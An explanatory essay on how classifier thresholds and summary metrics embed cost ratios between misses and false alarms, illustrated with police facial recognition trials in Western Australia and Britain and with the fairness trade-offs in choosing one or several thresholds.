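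It also doesn't show how people would, or should, respond if the stakes changed. Two courts might both convict when they are at least 95% sure of guilt, which implies that k is 1/19. Suppose the first chose 95% by weighing the two errors, while the second believes that nobody should be punished on weaker evidence. If both then hear cases of a crime for which a wrongful acquittal is ten times as bad and a wrongful conviction is no worse, the first court's ratio rises to 10/19, so it should convict anyone who is at least 66% likely to be guilty. The second court should keep its threshold at 95%.

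## How accuracy and other summary figures hide the choice

Both courts know which threshold they use and why, but people who compare classifiers often see only a summary figure, such as the accuracy in a research paper or the error rate in a police statement. These figures usually depend on a view of how bad each kind of error is, and the same classifier can score best at different thresholds on different figures.

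### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. A miss and a false alarm lower it by the same amount, so choosing a threshold by its accuracy means setting the cost ratio k at 1. In the running example, threshold A makes 1,000 errors among 10,000 people and threshold B makes 228, so their accuracies are 90.0% and 97.7%. An owner who flagged nobody would make 100 errors, all of them misses, for an accuracy of 99.0%.

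If the scores are calibrated, accuracy is highest at the default threshold of 0.5. The classifier is then 99.2% accurate, but it finds only about 30 of the 100 positive people. Labelling everyone negative would be only 0.2 percentage points less accurate.

Flores and colleagues point out that judging prostate cancer screening by accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, implies that erectile dysfunction, a side effect of treatment, is half as bad as death. If death counts as 1 and the side effect as 0.5, an unnecessary treatment does 0.5 of harm, and so does a missed cancer, because the patient dies but avoids the side effect. Few patients would choose those numbers, and other patients would disagree with those who did.

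Researchers who know that accuracy misleads when positive cases are rare often use F1 instead. It combines precision and the detection rate, and leaves out the negative cases that the classifier correctly passes:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses)

The three options then score as follows, with Youden's index for comparison.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Flag nobody |
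|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Detection rate minus false alarm rate | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 |

Each measure has a different winner, although nothing about the classifier or the people has changed.

F1 implies a cost ratio other than 1, even though it appears to count both errors equally. It is twice the number of people correctly flagged, divided by the number of positive people plus the number flagged. Flagging one more person, whose chance of being positive is p, therefore adds an average of 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. In the running example, the highest F1 is about 0.50, so the threshold is about 0.25 and the implied cost ratio k is about 3.

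As with a cap on one error rate, improving the classifier changes the implied ratio. If the classifier's highest F1 rose to 0.80, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and k would fall to 1.5. F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it can't exceed 0.5. A court that agreed with Blackstone about convicting the innocent would need a higher threshold, so it could not use F1 to choose its standard of proof.

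Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that the cost ratios behind accuracy and Youden's index are almost certainly inappropriate, because people adopt them for convenience without thinking about the harms.

### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't involve a threshold, so it can't help anyone choose one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In the running example, the AUC is about 0.97 whether the owner uses threshold A or threshold B. Researchers use AUC mainly to compare classifiers.

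When two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the larger area under its curve may be worse at every threshold that anyone would want to use. Crossing is common. In a 1998 comparison that Hand cites, only one of ten datasets had a classifier whose curve was highest throughout.

Hand's own objection is more basic. Let c be 1/(1 + k), which is also the best threshold if the scores are calibrated. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the expected cost per person is

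L(c) = c × (1 − π) × false alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × miss rate

where both rates are those at the best threshold for c. Someone who doesn't know the right value of c can average L(c) over many values, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Hand proved that if the weight on each value of c is the share of people who receive that score, the average is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

This is because a share c of the people with a calibrated score of c are positive. Multiplying c by the share of all people with that score gives the share of all people who are positive and have that score. The first half of the average pairs each of these positives with the negatives who score higher, and the second half pairs each negative with the positives who score lower. Both halves measure how often a negative scores higher than a positive, and the probability of this for a randomly chosen pair is 1 − AUC.

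Choosing the classifier with the highest AUC is thus the same as choosing the one with the lowest average cost, where the weights on different cost ratios come from each classifier's own scores. Those weights can be strange. In the running example, half the weight is on cost ratios above about 2,600, and only 3% is on ratios below 14. Widening the gap between the two bell curves to 3.5 would put half the weight on ratios above about 43,000. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. The harm of a miss depends on what happens to the patient, so the weights shouldn't change with the classifier.

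Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier and rescales the result so that a classifier that cannot separate the groups scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This makes comparisons consistent, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The 2009 default weights are highest where the two errors are equally bad, and only about 3% of the total weight goes to cost ratios above 9, so they would be a poor way to select a test for cancer screening. Hand recommends that researchers who have a view about the costs use their own weights and also report the standard version.

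Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on the owner always using the best threshold for the costs. They find this too optimistic, since many users have never heard of ROC curves, and a threshold that was best on test data may not be best later. They imagine instead that someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, while c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With costs scaled so that the two errors add up to 2, the expected cost is

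2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2

This also falls steadily as the AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier.

The mathematics is right, but it describes a way of setting the threshold that nobody should use. Setting it at a randomly chosen person's score flags about half the population on average. In the running example, the expected cost would be 0.490 with a perfect classifier and 0.500 with a useless one. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the costs, averaging c evenly from 0 to 1 gives the same result as treating the two errors as equally bad.

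Flach and colleagues note that Hand's criticism does not apply to the AUC's ordinary use as a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. Flores and colleagues think the AUC suits services that can help a fixed number of people, k, when nobody yet knows what k will be. But a hospital that can roughly estimate k should not choose a classifier by its AUC, because neither interpretation uses that estimate.

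### What researchers report, and a narrower average

Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to analyse 2,610 papers and find out which measures researchers use. The papers came from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common measure in papers on binary classifiers at both ICML and FAccT, where more than half of those papers reported it. The AUC came second at those two conferences and first at CHIL. The error bars account for sampling but not for the model's misreadings, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking.

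Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Critics object that squared error gives weight to every possible threshold, including those that imply cost ratios no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues therefore average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. Their method raises any predicted probability below a to a, and lowers any above b to b, before calculating the squared error. It then subtracts the error that would remain even with perfect predictions, and divides by b − a.

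Suppose a hospital considers any threshold from 2% to 10% reasonable, so that k is between 9 and 49. It would miss a woman with cancer who scores 1% at every threshold in that range, and the penalty for missing her is (0.98² − 0.90²)/0.08, or 1.88. It would flag a healthy woman who scores 50% at every threshold in the range, and the penalty for flagging her is (0.10² − 0.02²)/0.08, or 0.12. The miss therefore counts about 16 times as much as the false alarm. The penalty for a healthy woman who scores 90% is also 0.12, because the hospital would flag her at the same thresholds as the woman who scores 50%.

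Narrowing the range of thresholds can change which classifier looks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the range of published recommendations for preventive treatment with the drug tamoxifen. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the recommended range, its error was 18% lower than theirs. All four models ranked women rather poorly, with AUCs of about 0.6, so the example is better evidence about the scoring methods than about the models.

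A researcher who reports a range must say which cost ratios are plausible, and readers can disagree with that judgment. Here the range implies a cost ratio between 32 and 59.

### Net benefit, decision curves and cost curves

Net benefit is a summary figure for a single cost ratio. It is the number of true positives, minus the number of false alarms divided by k, per person assessed:

net benefit = (true positives − false alarms / k) / number of people

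Dividing by k is the same as multiplying by the odds of the threshold, t/(1 − t). An increase of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to finding one more positive person in every 100 without any extra false alarms. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

An alternative is to add up the harm. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, use a version in which the costs of a false alarm and a miss always add up to 2:

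loss = 2 × ((1 − c) × misses + c × false alarms) / number of people

The following table gives both figures for the running example, multiplied by 10,000.

| Cost ratio k | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Net benefit, flag everyone | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −900 | −128 | −9,800 | 1,000 | 228 |
| 9 | −20 | 48 | −1,000 | 216 | 94 |
| 39.6 | 65 | 65 | −150 | 68 | 68 |
| 99 | 80 | 68 | 0 | 40 | 63 |

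The two measures always agree about which threshold is better. At a ratio of 1, the loss is the number of errors, so accuracy corresponds to only one of many possible ratios. At a ratio of 9, threshold A is worse than flagging nobody, but its accuracy and detection rate, both 90%, don't show this.

A decision curve plots a classifier's net benefit against the threshold. The cut-off and the cost ratio change together along the curve. In the running example, the net benefit is 80 per 10,000 at a threshold of 1%, where the owner would use A, and about 56 at 7%, where the owner would use B. The graph usually includes lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody, and the classifier is worth using wherever its curve is above both. Decision curves are the main way medical researchers assess whether a prediction model would be useful.

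A cost curve plots the loss against c. Each threshold produces a straight line, and the cost curve follows the lowest line at each value of c. The lines for A and B cross where c is about 2.5% and k is 39.6. A variant called the Brier curve uses c itself as the threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. Any gap between the two curves is loss that better calibration could remove.

These graphs let readers look up the result for their own cost ratio, so they are much more informative than a single figure. But they still rest on assumptions. Decision curves and Brier curves set the threshold as if the scores were calibrated. The ordinary cost curve is drawn as if the owner always finds the best threshold, so it tends to make the classifier look better than it will be in use. Millard and colleagues also assume that prevalence will be the same in use as in testing, although the original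 cost curves allow for changes by combining prevalence and cost on the horizontal axis. All of these graphs treat misses as equally bad as one another, and do the same for false alarms.

Averaging across the graph brings back the earlier difficulty. Net benefit values each true positive at 1 and varies the penalty for a false alarm, while the loss fixes the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a missed case. One classifier can therefore have a better average net benefit than another but a worse average loss, even though the two measures agree at every threshold.

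### Errors per face scanned

Police forces that use live facial recognition often report an error rate with a very large denominator. The cameras scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A false alarm is an alert that wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the list.

Western Australia's police began a five-month trial of facial recognition in June 2026. After three months they had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The police gave the error rate as about 0.0009%, which is the eight wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned, but 3.8% of the alerts were wrong.

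Western Australia Police Force's page *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the final totals. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The page gives this as 0.00065%, which is the share of all faces scanned, and describes it as "a high level of system accuracy". It doesn't mention that 3.1% of the alerts were wrong.

Both percentages are correct. Almost everyone who walked past was not on the list, so the first figure, 0.00065%, is close to the false alarm rate, and it measures how unlikely a wrong alert is for a passer-by. Someone officers have just stopped would want to know the share of alerts that are wrong. Publishing only the first figure is a problem because it would look tiny in almost any circumstances. With ten times as many false alarms, 24% of the alerts would have been wrong, but the published rate would still have been only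 0.0065%.

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups disputed the calculation. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the error rate should be the share of the 122 people arrested who were not eventually convicted, which would be 50% if half were not. That share doesn't measure recognition errors, because a camera can correctly recognise a person whom a court later acquits. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest and that each ended in a conversation. If so, false alarms did fairly little harm in this trial, which is relevant to the cost ratio but isn't a reason to leave out the 3.1%.

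Essex Police in England scanned 383,356 faces and received 61 alerts, one of them wrong. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) gives the accuracy as 99.9997%. That figure counts false alarms but not misses, so a system that was switched off would score 100%. In a trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces. Their only alert in six months was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, yet by the same measure their accuracy was at least 99.9998%, slightly higher than Essex's.

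London's Metropolitan Police uses the same denominator. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, or 0.0003%. Officers spoke to six of the ten people, each for under five minutes, and arrested none of them.

The Metropolitan Police's official log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has the counts needed to calculate the other figure, the share of alerts that were false. Up to 16 October, it lists about 2,900 alerts and confirms 17 as false, or 0.6%. It lists about 50 more as true but unconfirmed, so the share could be as high as 2.3%. In a deployment at Cricklewood in August, one of six alerts was false, but the log gives the rate as 0.028% because it divides by the roughly 3,500 faces the cameras saw. For a deployment at Uxbridge in October, with one false alert and 12,308 faces, the log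 gives 0.00008%, which does not look out of place but is 100 times too small. The correct figure is 0.008%, and somebody apparently forgot to convert a fraction into a percentage.

A smaller share of alerts was wrong in London than in Western Australia, but that doesn't mean London's threshold is better. Both forces use the same algorithm, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). London's cameras led to roughly 300 arrests per million faces in the year to September 2025, compared with 88 in Western Australia. If wanted people were more common among those passing the cameras in London, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be higher there even if the error rates were identical.

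An overall rate also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Eight of London's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but even if half of the people scanned had been black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time. To judge the imbalance properly, we would need to know how many faces were scanned in each group.

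None of these totals includes misses. London's log has no column for wanted people who walked past without an alert, and the official figures for Holyhead in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) also omit them. Counting them on the street is hard because nobody knows who they were. A force could estimate the detection rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

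Rob Watts, president of Corsight AI, which supplies Essex, told Biometric Update that accuracy is "also a matter of settings". He said a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only when a match is nearly certain, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at footage even if the match was only 90% certain. If that 90% were a calibrated probability, using it as a threshold would imply that losing the murderer's trail is a ninth as bad as checking the wrong footage. But face-matching systems usually report similarity, not probability, so this calculation doesn't apply to London's threshold of 0.64.

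### What a report needs to state

For a reader to recover the choice behind a threshold, a report needs at least the following:

- the threshold, and whether the score is a calibrated probability
- the numbers of true positives, false alarms, misses and correctly passed negatives
- the same four numbers at a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold
- the cost ratio, or range of ratios, that the owner had in mind, and who chose it
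- what happens to people after a false alarm and after a miss

The four counts give the prevalence and every rate in this section, and they also limit which values of k the owner can consistently hold. Threshold A finds 90 people and raises 990 false alarms, so it beats flagging nobody only if k is above 11. Compared with flagging everyone, it misses ten people and avoids 8,910 false alarms, so it is better only if k is below 891. Adding the counts for threshold B raises the lower limit to 39.6, and counts for thresholds close to A would narrow the range to about 99, A's implied cost ratio. A calibrated threshold of 1% would give that ratio directly, but the counts work for any kind of score.

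The last two items can't come from the data. An owner may have intended a ratio of 20 but set the threshold badly, and readers can notice this only if the report states the intended ratio as well as the results.

By this standard, the Western Australian figures show very little. The force calls its threshold "conservative" but doesn't give its value. It reported 283 correct alerts and nine wrong ones. Leaving aside any harm from scanning everyone else, using the system is better than not using it if missing someone on the list is at least 3% as bad as wrongly stopping a passer-by. Without a count of misses, we can't set an upper limit on that ratio, so the published results are compatible with almost any view of how the two errors compare.

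## Police face searches: a threshold raised and lowered again

In late 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches of a national database because the software was wrongly matching some groups of people far more often than others. They soon lowered it because forces complained that they were getting fewer possible suspects.

These searches start after a crime, unlike live cameras, which scan passers-by. An officer has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and software compares it with custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. The software scores each photograph for similarity and lists those that reach the threshold. If the unknown person is on file but not on the list, the search is a miss. If the person isn't on file, any face on the list is a false alarm, and an innocent person may come under suspicion.

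### How the threshold moved

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, and police search them about 25,000 times a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The ministry added face searches in 2013 and upgraded them in 2021. The software comes from the company Cognitec. In the winter of 2023, the ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test it.

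Internal police documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision.

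Accounts differ on the dates. Wilding and Boffey report that the reversal came the month after the order. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the police inspectorate later found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. On either account, the higher threshold lasted no more than a couple of months, and perhaps only a few weeks.

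The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given how regularly the two bodies spoke. In its own summary, the Home Office conceded only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, speaking for the commissioners who oversee local forces, more bluntly described "a concerning in-built bias".

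Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal about a week later. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell them what threshold the police were now using.

### What the laboratory measured

The test in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures included custody-style photographs, selfies and ordinary snapshots. The laboratory searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In 3,513 searches the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

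With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The software is therefore extremely good at ranking faces when the pictures are clear. But without a threshold it returns somebody even when the person searched for isn't on file, so police need a way to tell when the best match isn't good enough.

The laboratory reported results at five thresholds. The last column below shows how many extra false alarms occur for each extra person found when the threshold drops by one step, assuming that half of all searches are for someone on file.

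| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Extra false alarms per extra person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | n/a |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds very few false alarms for each extra person identified. Lowering it further to 0.80 makes sense only if failing to identify someone is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and to 0.75 only if it is about 21 times as bad.

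The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. If the Home Office's figure comes from these tests, the police have accepted at least the 1.6 false alarms, and possibly many more.

The assumption that half of searches have a true match on file may be too high. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted only 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland. Some of the other searches may have failed because the picture was poor, so this count doesn't measure how many people were on file. But if the true share were one in ten, each figure in the last column would be nine times as large. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would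 then add 14 false alarms per extra person found, and lowering it again to 0.75 would add 187.

The test's error rates are also poor predictions of those in police work, because the conditions differ. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a CCTV camera may catch a suspect from above in bad light. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so police might have to adjust the threshold.

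The false alarm rate also depends on database size. The national database is about 105 times as large as the one in the test, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike. If every image carried the same small, independent chance of a wrong match, a false alarm rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% on the national database, and 2.7% would become 94%. These estimates are surely too high, because some faces have many lookalikes and others have few, so the wrong matches would be concentrated in fewer searches. Still, a threshold of 0.85 on the national database could easily produce more false alarms than 0.80 did in the test.

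### What the fall from 56% to 14% means

Forces measured the drawback of the higher threshold by the share of searches that returned at least one face. This is a bad measure because it counts false alarms as successes, so a system that returned a random face every time would score 100%.

The important number is how many of the lost results were correct, which depends on how well the software performs on real police images. The following table works through two possibilities, both assuming for simplicity that the higher threshold produced no false alarms.

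| | Images as clear as the laboratory's | Much poorer images |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the higher threshold | 97.4% | 40% |
| Detection rate at the lower threshold | 99.8% | 90% |
| Searches for someone on file | 14% | 35% |
| People found only at the lower threshold, per 1,000 searches | about 3 | 175 |
| Extra false alarms at the lower threshold, per 1,000 searches | about 417 | 245 |

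In the first case, lowering the threshold added about 120 false alarms for each person it helped to find, so the forces had lost almost nothing of value. In the second, it added 1.4, and their complaint was justified. The second set of detection rates is invented, and the true figure could lie between these two or outside them. The police could find out by rerunning searches from old cases, where the suspect was later identified, at both thresholds.

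It isn't clear that anyone did this before the reversal. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found in 2026 that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from face searches. At around 300,000 searches a year, the difference between 14% and 56% is about 126,000 more searches that return a possible suspect. A rough estimate of how many of those suspects are the right person would be useful.

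### Unequal errors at the same threshold

At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women, so ethnicity alone doesn't explain the difference. The figure for White women seems to rest on a false alarm in about one search, so the true gap between Black and White women could be much smaller or larger than a hundredfold, though chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this wide.

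The gap may be narrower on the national database than in the test. Most wrong matches belong to the same group as the person in the search picture, and the test database contained equal numbers from each group. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, about 1% of people are Black women and 13% White women. If the national database has the same mix, it holds about six times as many images of Black women as the test database did, and about 84 times as many of White women. Both false alarm rates would then rise, but the rate for White women would probably rise more.

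A false alarm harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, so only people already on file are at risk. The laboratory calculated who would come up if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but would account for 9% of the wrong top matches, compared with 4% without a threshold. But in 1,000 searches for people not on file, a Black woman would wrongly come top about 12 times with the threshold and 40 times without it. The threshold makes false alarms less equally distributed but rarer for everyone, which seems clearly better than having more of them distributed more equally.

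Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the inequality in false alarms, since there were none for any group, but it created an inequality in missed cases. At 0.90 the software found 99.0% of the Asian men who were on file and only 83.0% of the Black men. This doesn't obviously harm Black men in searches for suspects, because a suspect may benefit from not being found. It would harm them in searches for missing people, which police also carry out with this software, and it would harm the victims of any suspects who escaped.

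### One threshold or several

Computer scientists disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates or equal thresholds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that a classifier should have the same detection rate and the same false alarm rate in every group, or at least the same detection rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group, sometimes with some randomness, can often achieve this. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, studied decisions about which defendants to hold before trial. They pointed out that a single threshold for everyone does the most good if the scores are calibrated and each kind of error is equally harmful whoever suffers it.

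Suppose a court detains defendants who have at least a 50% chance of offending if released. It assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, using risk scores that are perfectly calibrated in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.6 (detained) | 500 | 200 |
| People with a score of 0.2 (released) | 500 | 800 |
| People who would offend | 400 | 280 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
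| Detection rate | 75% | 43% |
| False alarm rate | 33% | 11% |

A harmless person in Group 1 is three times as likely to be in jail as a harmless person in Group 2. The court could cut Group 1's false alarm rate to 11% by releasing 333 of its higher-risk members, about 200 of whom would offend. Or it could raise Group 2's rate to 33% by detaining 200 of its lower-risk members, about 160 of whom would have done nothing wrong. Either way, the court would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

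No cleverer algorithm could avoid the conflict unless it predicted perfectly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived it from an identity that holds for any classifier:

false alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision)/precision × π/(1 − π)

Two groups that differ in prevalence (π) can't have equal precision, detection rates and false alarm rates all at once, except in trivial cases such as perfect prediction. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. Scores that are calibrated in both groups generally can't also have the same average for both groups' positive members and the same average for both groups' negative members.

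The same conflict would arise in face searches even if the software made errors at equal rates for every group, because a larger share of its results would be correct in a group where a higher proportion of searches were for someone on file.

Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates across groups. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads whenever it is above one half. Nothing about this seems unfair to anyone. But if the people are split between two rooms with different mixes of coins, the error rates in the rooms will usually differ. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates, although it might require calibration within each group.

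In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) responds to the emphasis on calibration by arguing that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we should treat them. Hellman regards a difference between groups in the ratio of false alarms to misses as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it, because someone may have weighed the two errors differently for each group. This evidence is rather weak when scores are calibrated, because the same weighting, such as Blackstone's ten guilty persons to one innocent, can produce very different ratios of errors in different groups.

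Hedden's argument seems stronger to the extent that scores mean the same thing for everybody, which similarity scores do not. The next table shows results between 0.80 and 0.85 in the laboratory's data, again assuming that half of searches are for someone on file.

| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate gained by moving from 0.85 to 0.80 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| False alarm rate added | 8.7 points | 0.1 points |
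| Chance that a result in this range is correct | about 14% | about 95% |

A score in this range means "probably the wrong person" for a Black woman and "almost certainly the right one" for a White woman. Using 0.80 for both is therefore not a single threshold in the sense that Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend, because their argument is about probabilities. For someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best of the five tested thresholds is 0.85 for Black women and 0.80 for White women. Equal false alarm rates would also require a higher threshold for Black women. The two camps would disagree about the exact numbers, but neither has a good reason to favour one similarity threshold for everyone. (At a ratio of about eight, 0.80 happens to be the best of the five for both groups, but a test with finer steps would probably separate them.)

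Using separate thresholds would require an officer or another algorithm to guess the sex and ethnicity of the unknown person in the picture. A threshold that depends on race might also count as direct discrimination under British equality law. Engineers could instead convert similarity scores into probabilities, perhaps by accounting for how many near-lookalikes each face has in the database, and then apply one threshold to the result. Or the police could raise the threshold for everyone. At 0.85, the false alarm rate for Black women fell to 1.2%, and the overall detection rate was only 1.6 points lower than at 0.80. The trade-off may be worse with blurred CCTV images than it was in the laboratory.

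### Whether officers catch the false alarms

The main defence of a low threshold is that people, not the software, make the decisions. According to the Home Office, a trained operator looks at every possible match, and an investigating officer checks it again and must look for other evidence before acting. If these checks work, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a miss may leave a violent criminal unidentified. It would then be easy to justify treating a miss as 20 or more times worse than a false alarm.

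This argument is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. But nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake, and forces may not recognise or report every wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance, cites two cases that it attributes to facial recognition. In one of them, police held a man for nine hours.

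HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026 and published its findings that November. Experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs corroboration, but some junior colleagues did not, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. The inspectors also found a small number of cases in which too much reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. They could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

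A Home Office survey of 779 database users also found that nearly two thirds could not remember any facial recognition training in the past year, Biometric Update reports. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and they may not be typical.

Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their searches, which should show how often the checks fail. According to figures reported by LBC, two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 submitted incomplete figures or none. The ICO's own audits found that Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the national database, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant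 with data regulations*.

The inspectors found few bad cases, and they consider the searches valuable when police use them properly. But k depends on how reliably officers reject false alarms. The police have very little data on that, and the laboratory tested only the software.

The checks are also likely to be hard. The software picks out the most similar faces from 19 million, so a false alarm is likely to look a lot like the suspect. Psychologists have found that people are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, which could make mistakes more common for the same groups on which the software performs worst.

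Even good checking wouldn't make the error rates equal. If officers rejected 95% of false alarms in every group, the laboratory's rates at 0.80 would fall to about 0.5% for Black women and 0.005% for White women. Far fewer people would suffer, which matters most, but Black women would bear the same share of the remaining risk as before. The inspectors also found that police could still search images they should have deleted under their own rules, so some of the people who bear this risk should not be in the database at all.

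### Live cameras and the planned law

Police forces also choose the match threshold for live cameras, and no law sets the number. The National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted that figure, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. But police can lower it without asking a judge, as the MP Dawn Butler pointed out in 2024. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, says some live systems use 0.6, as did the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2024–25. The force itself states 0.64, so POST may have rounded the figure, or the settings may actually differ. Outsiders can't tell how much a difference would matter without results at both settings.

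A false alarm from a live camera can do harm within seconds, before anyone has looked for other evidence. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, told journalists that Metropolitan Police officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved that the cameras had identified the wrong man. He took the force to court. In November 2026 the same force began a six-month trial of handheld devices, which compare a photograph of someone an officer has stopped with the force's custody images. The device returns the best match above a set threshold, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*, and the officer can at least ask the person who they are.

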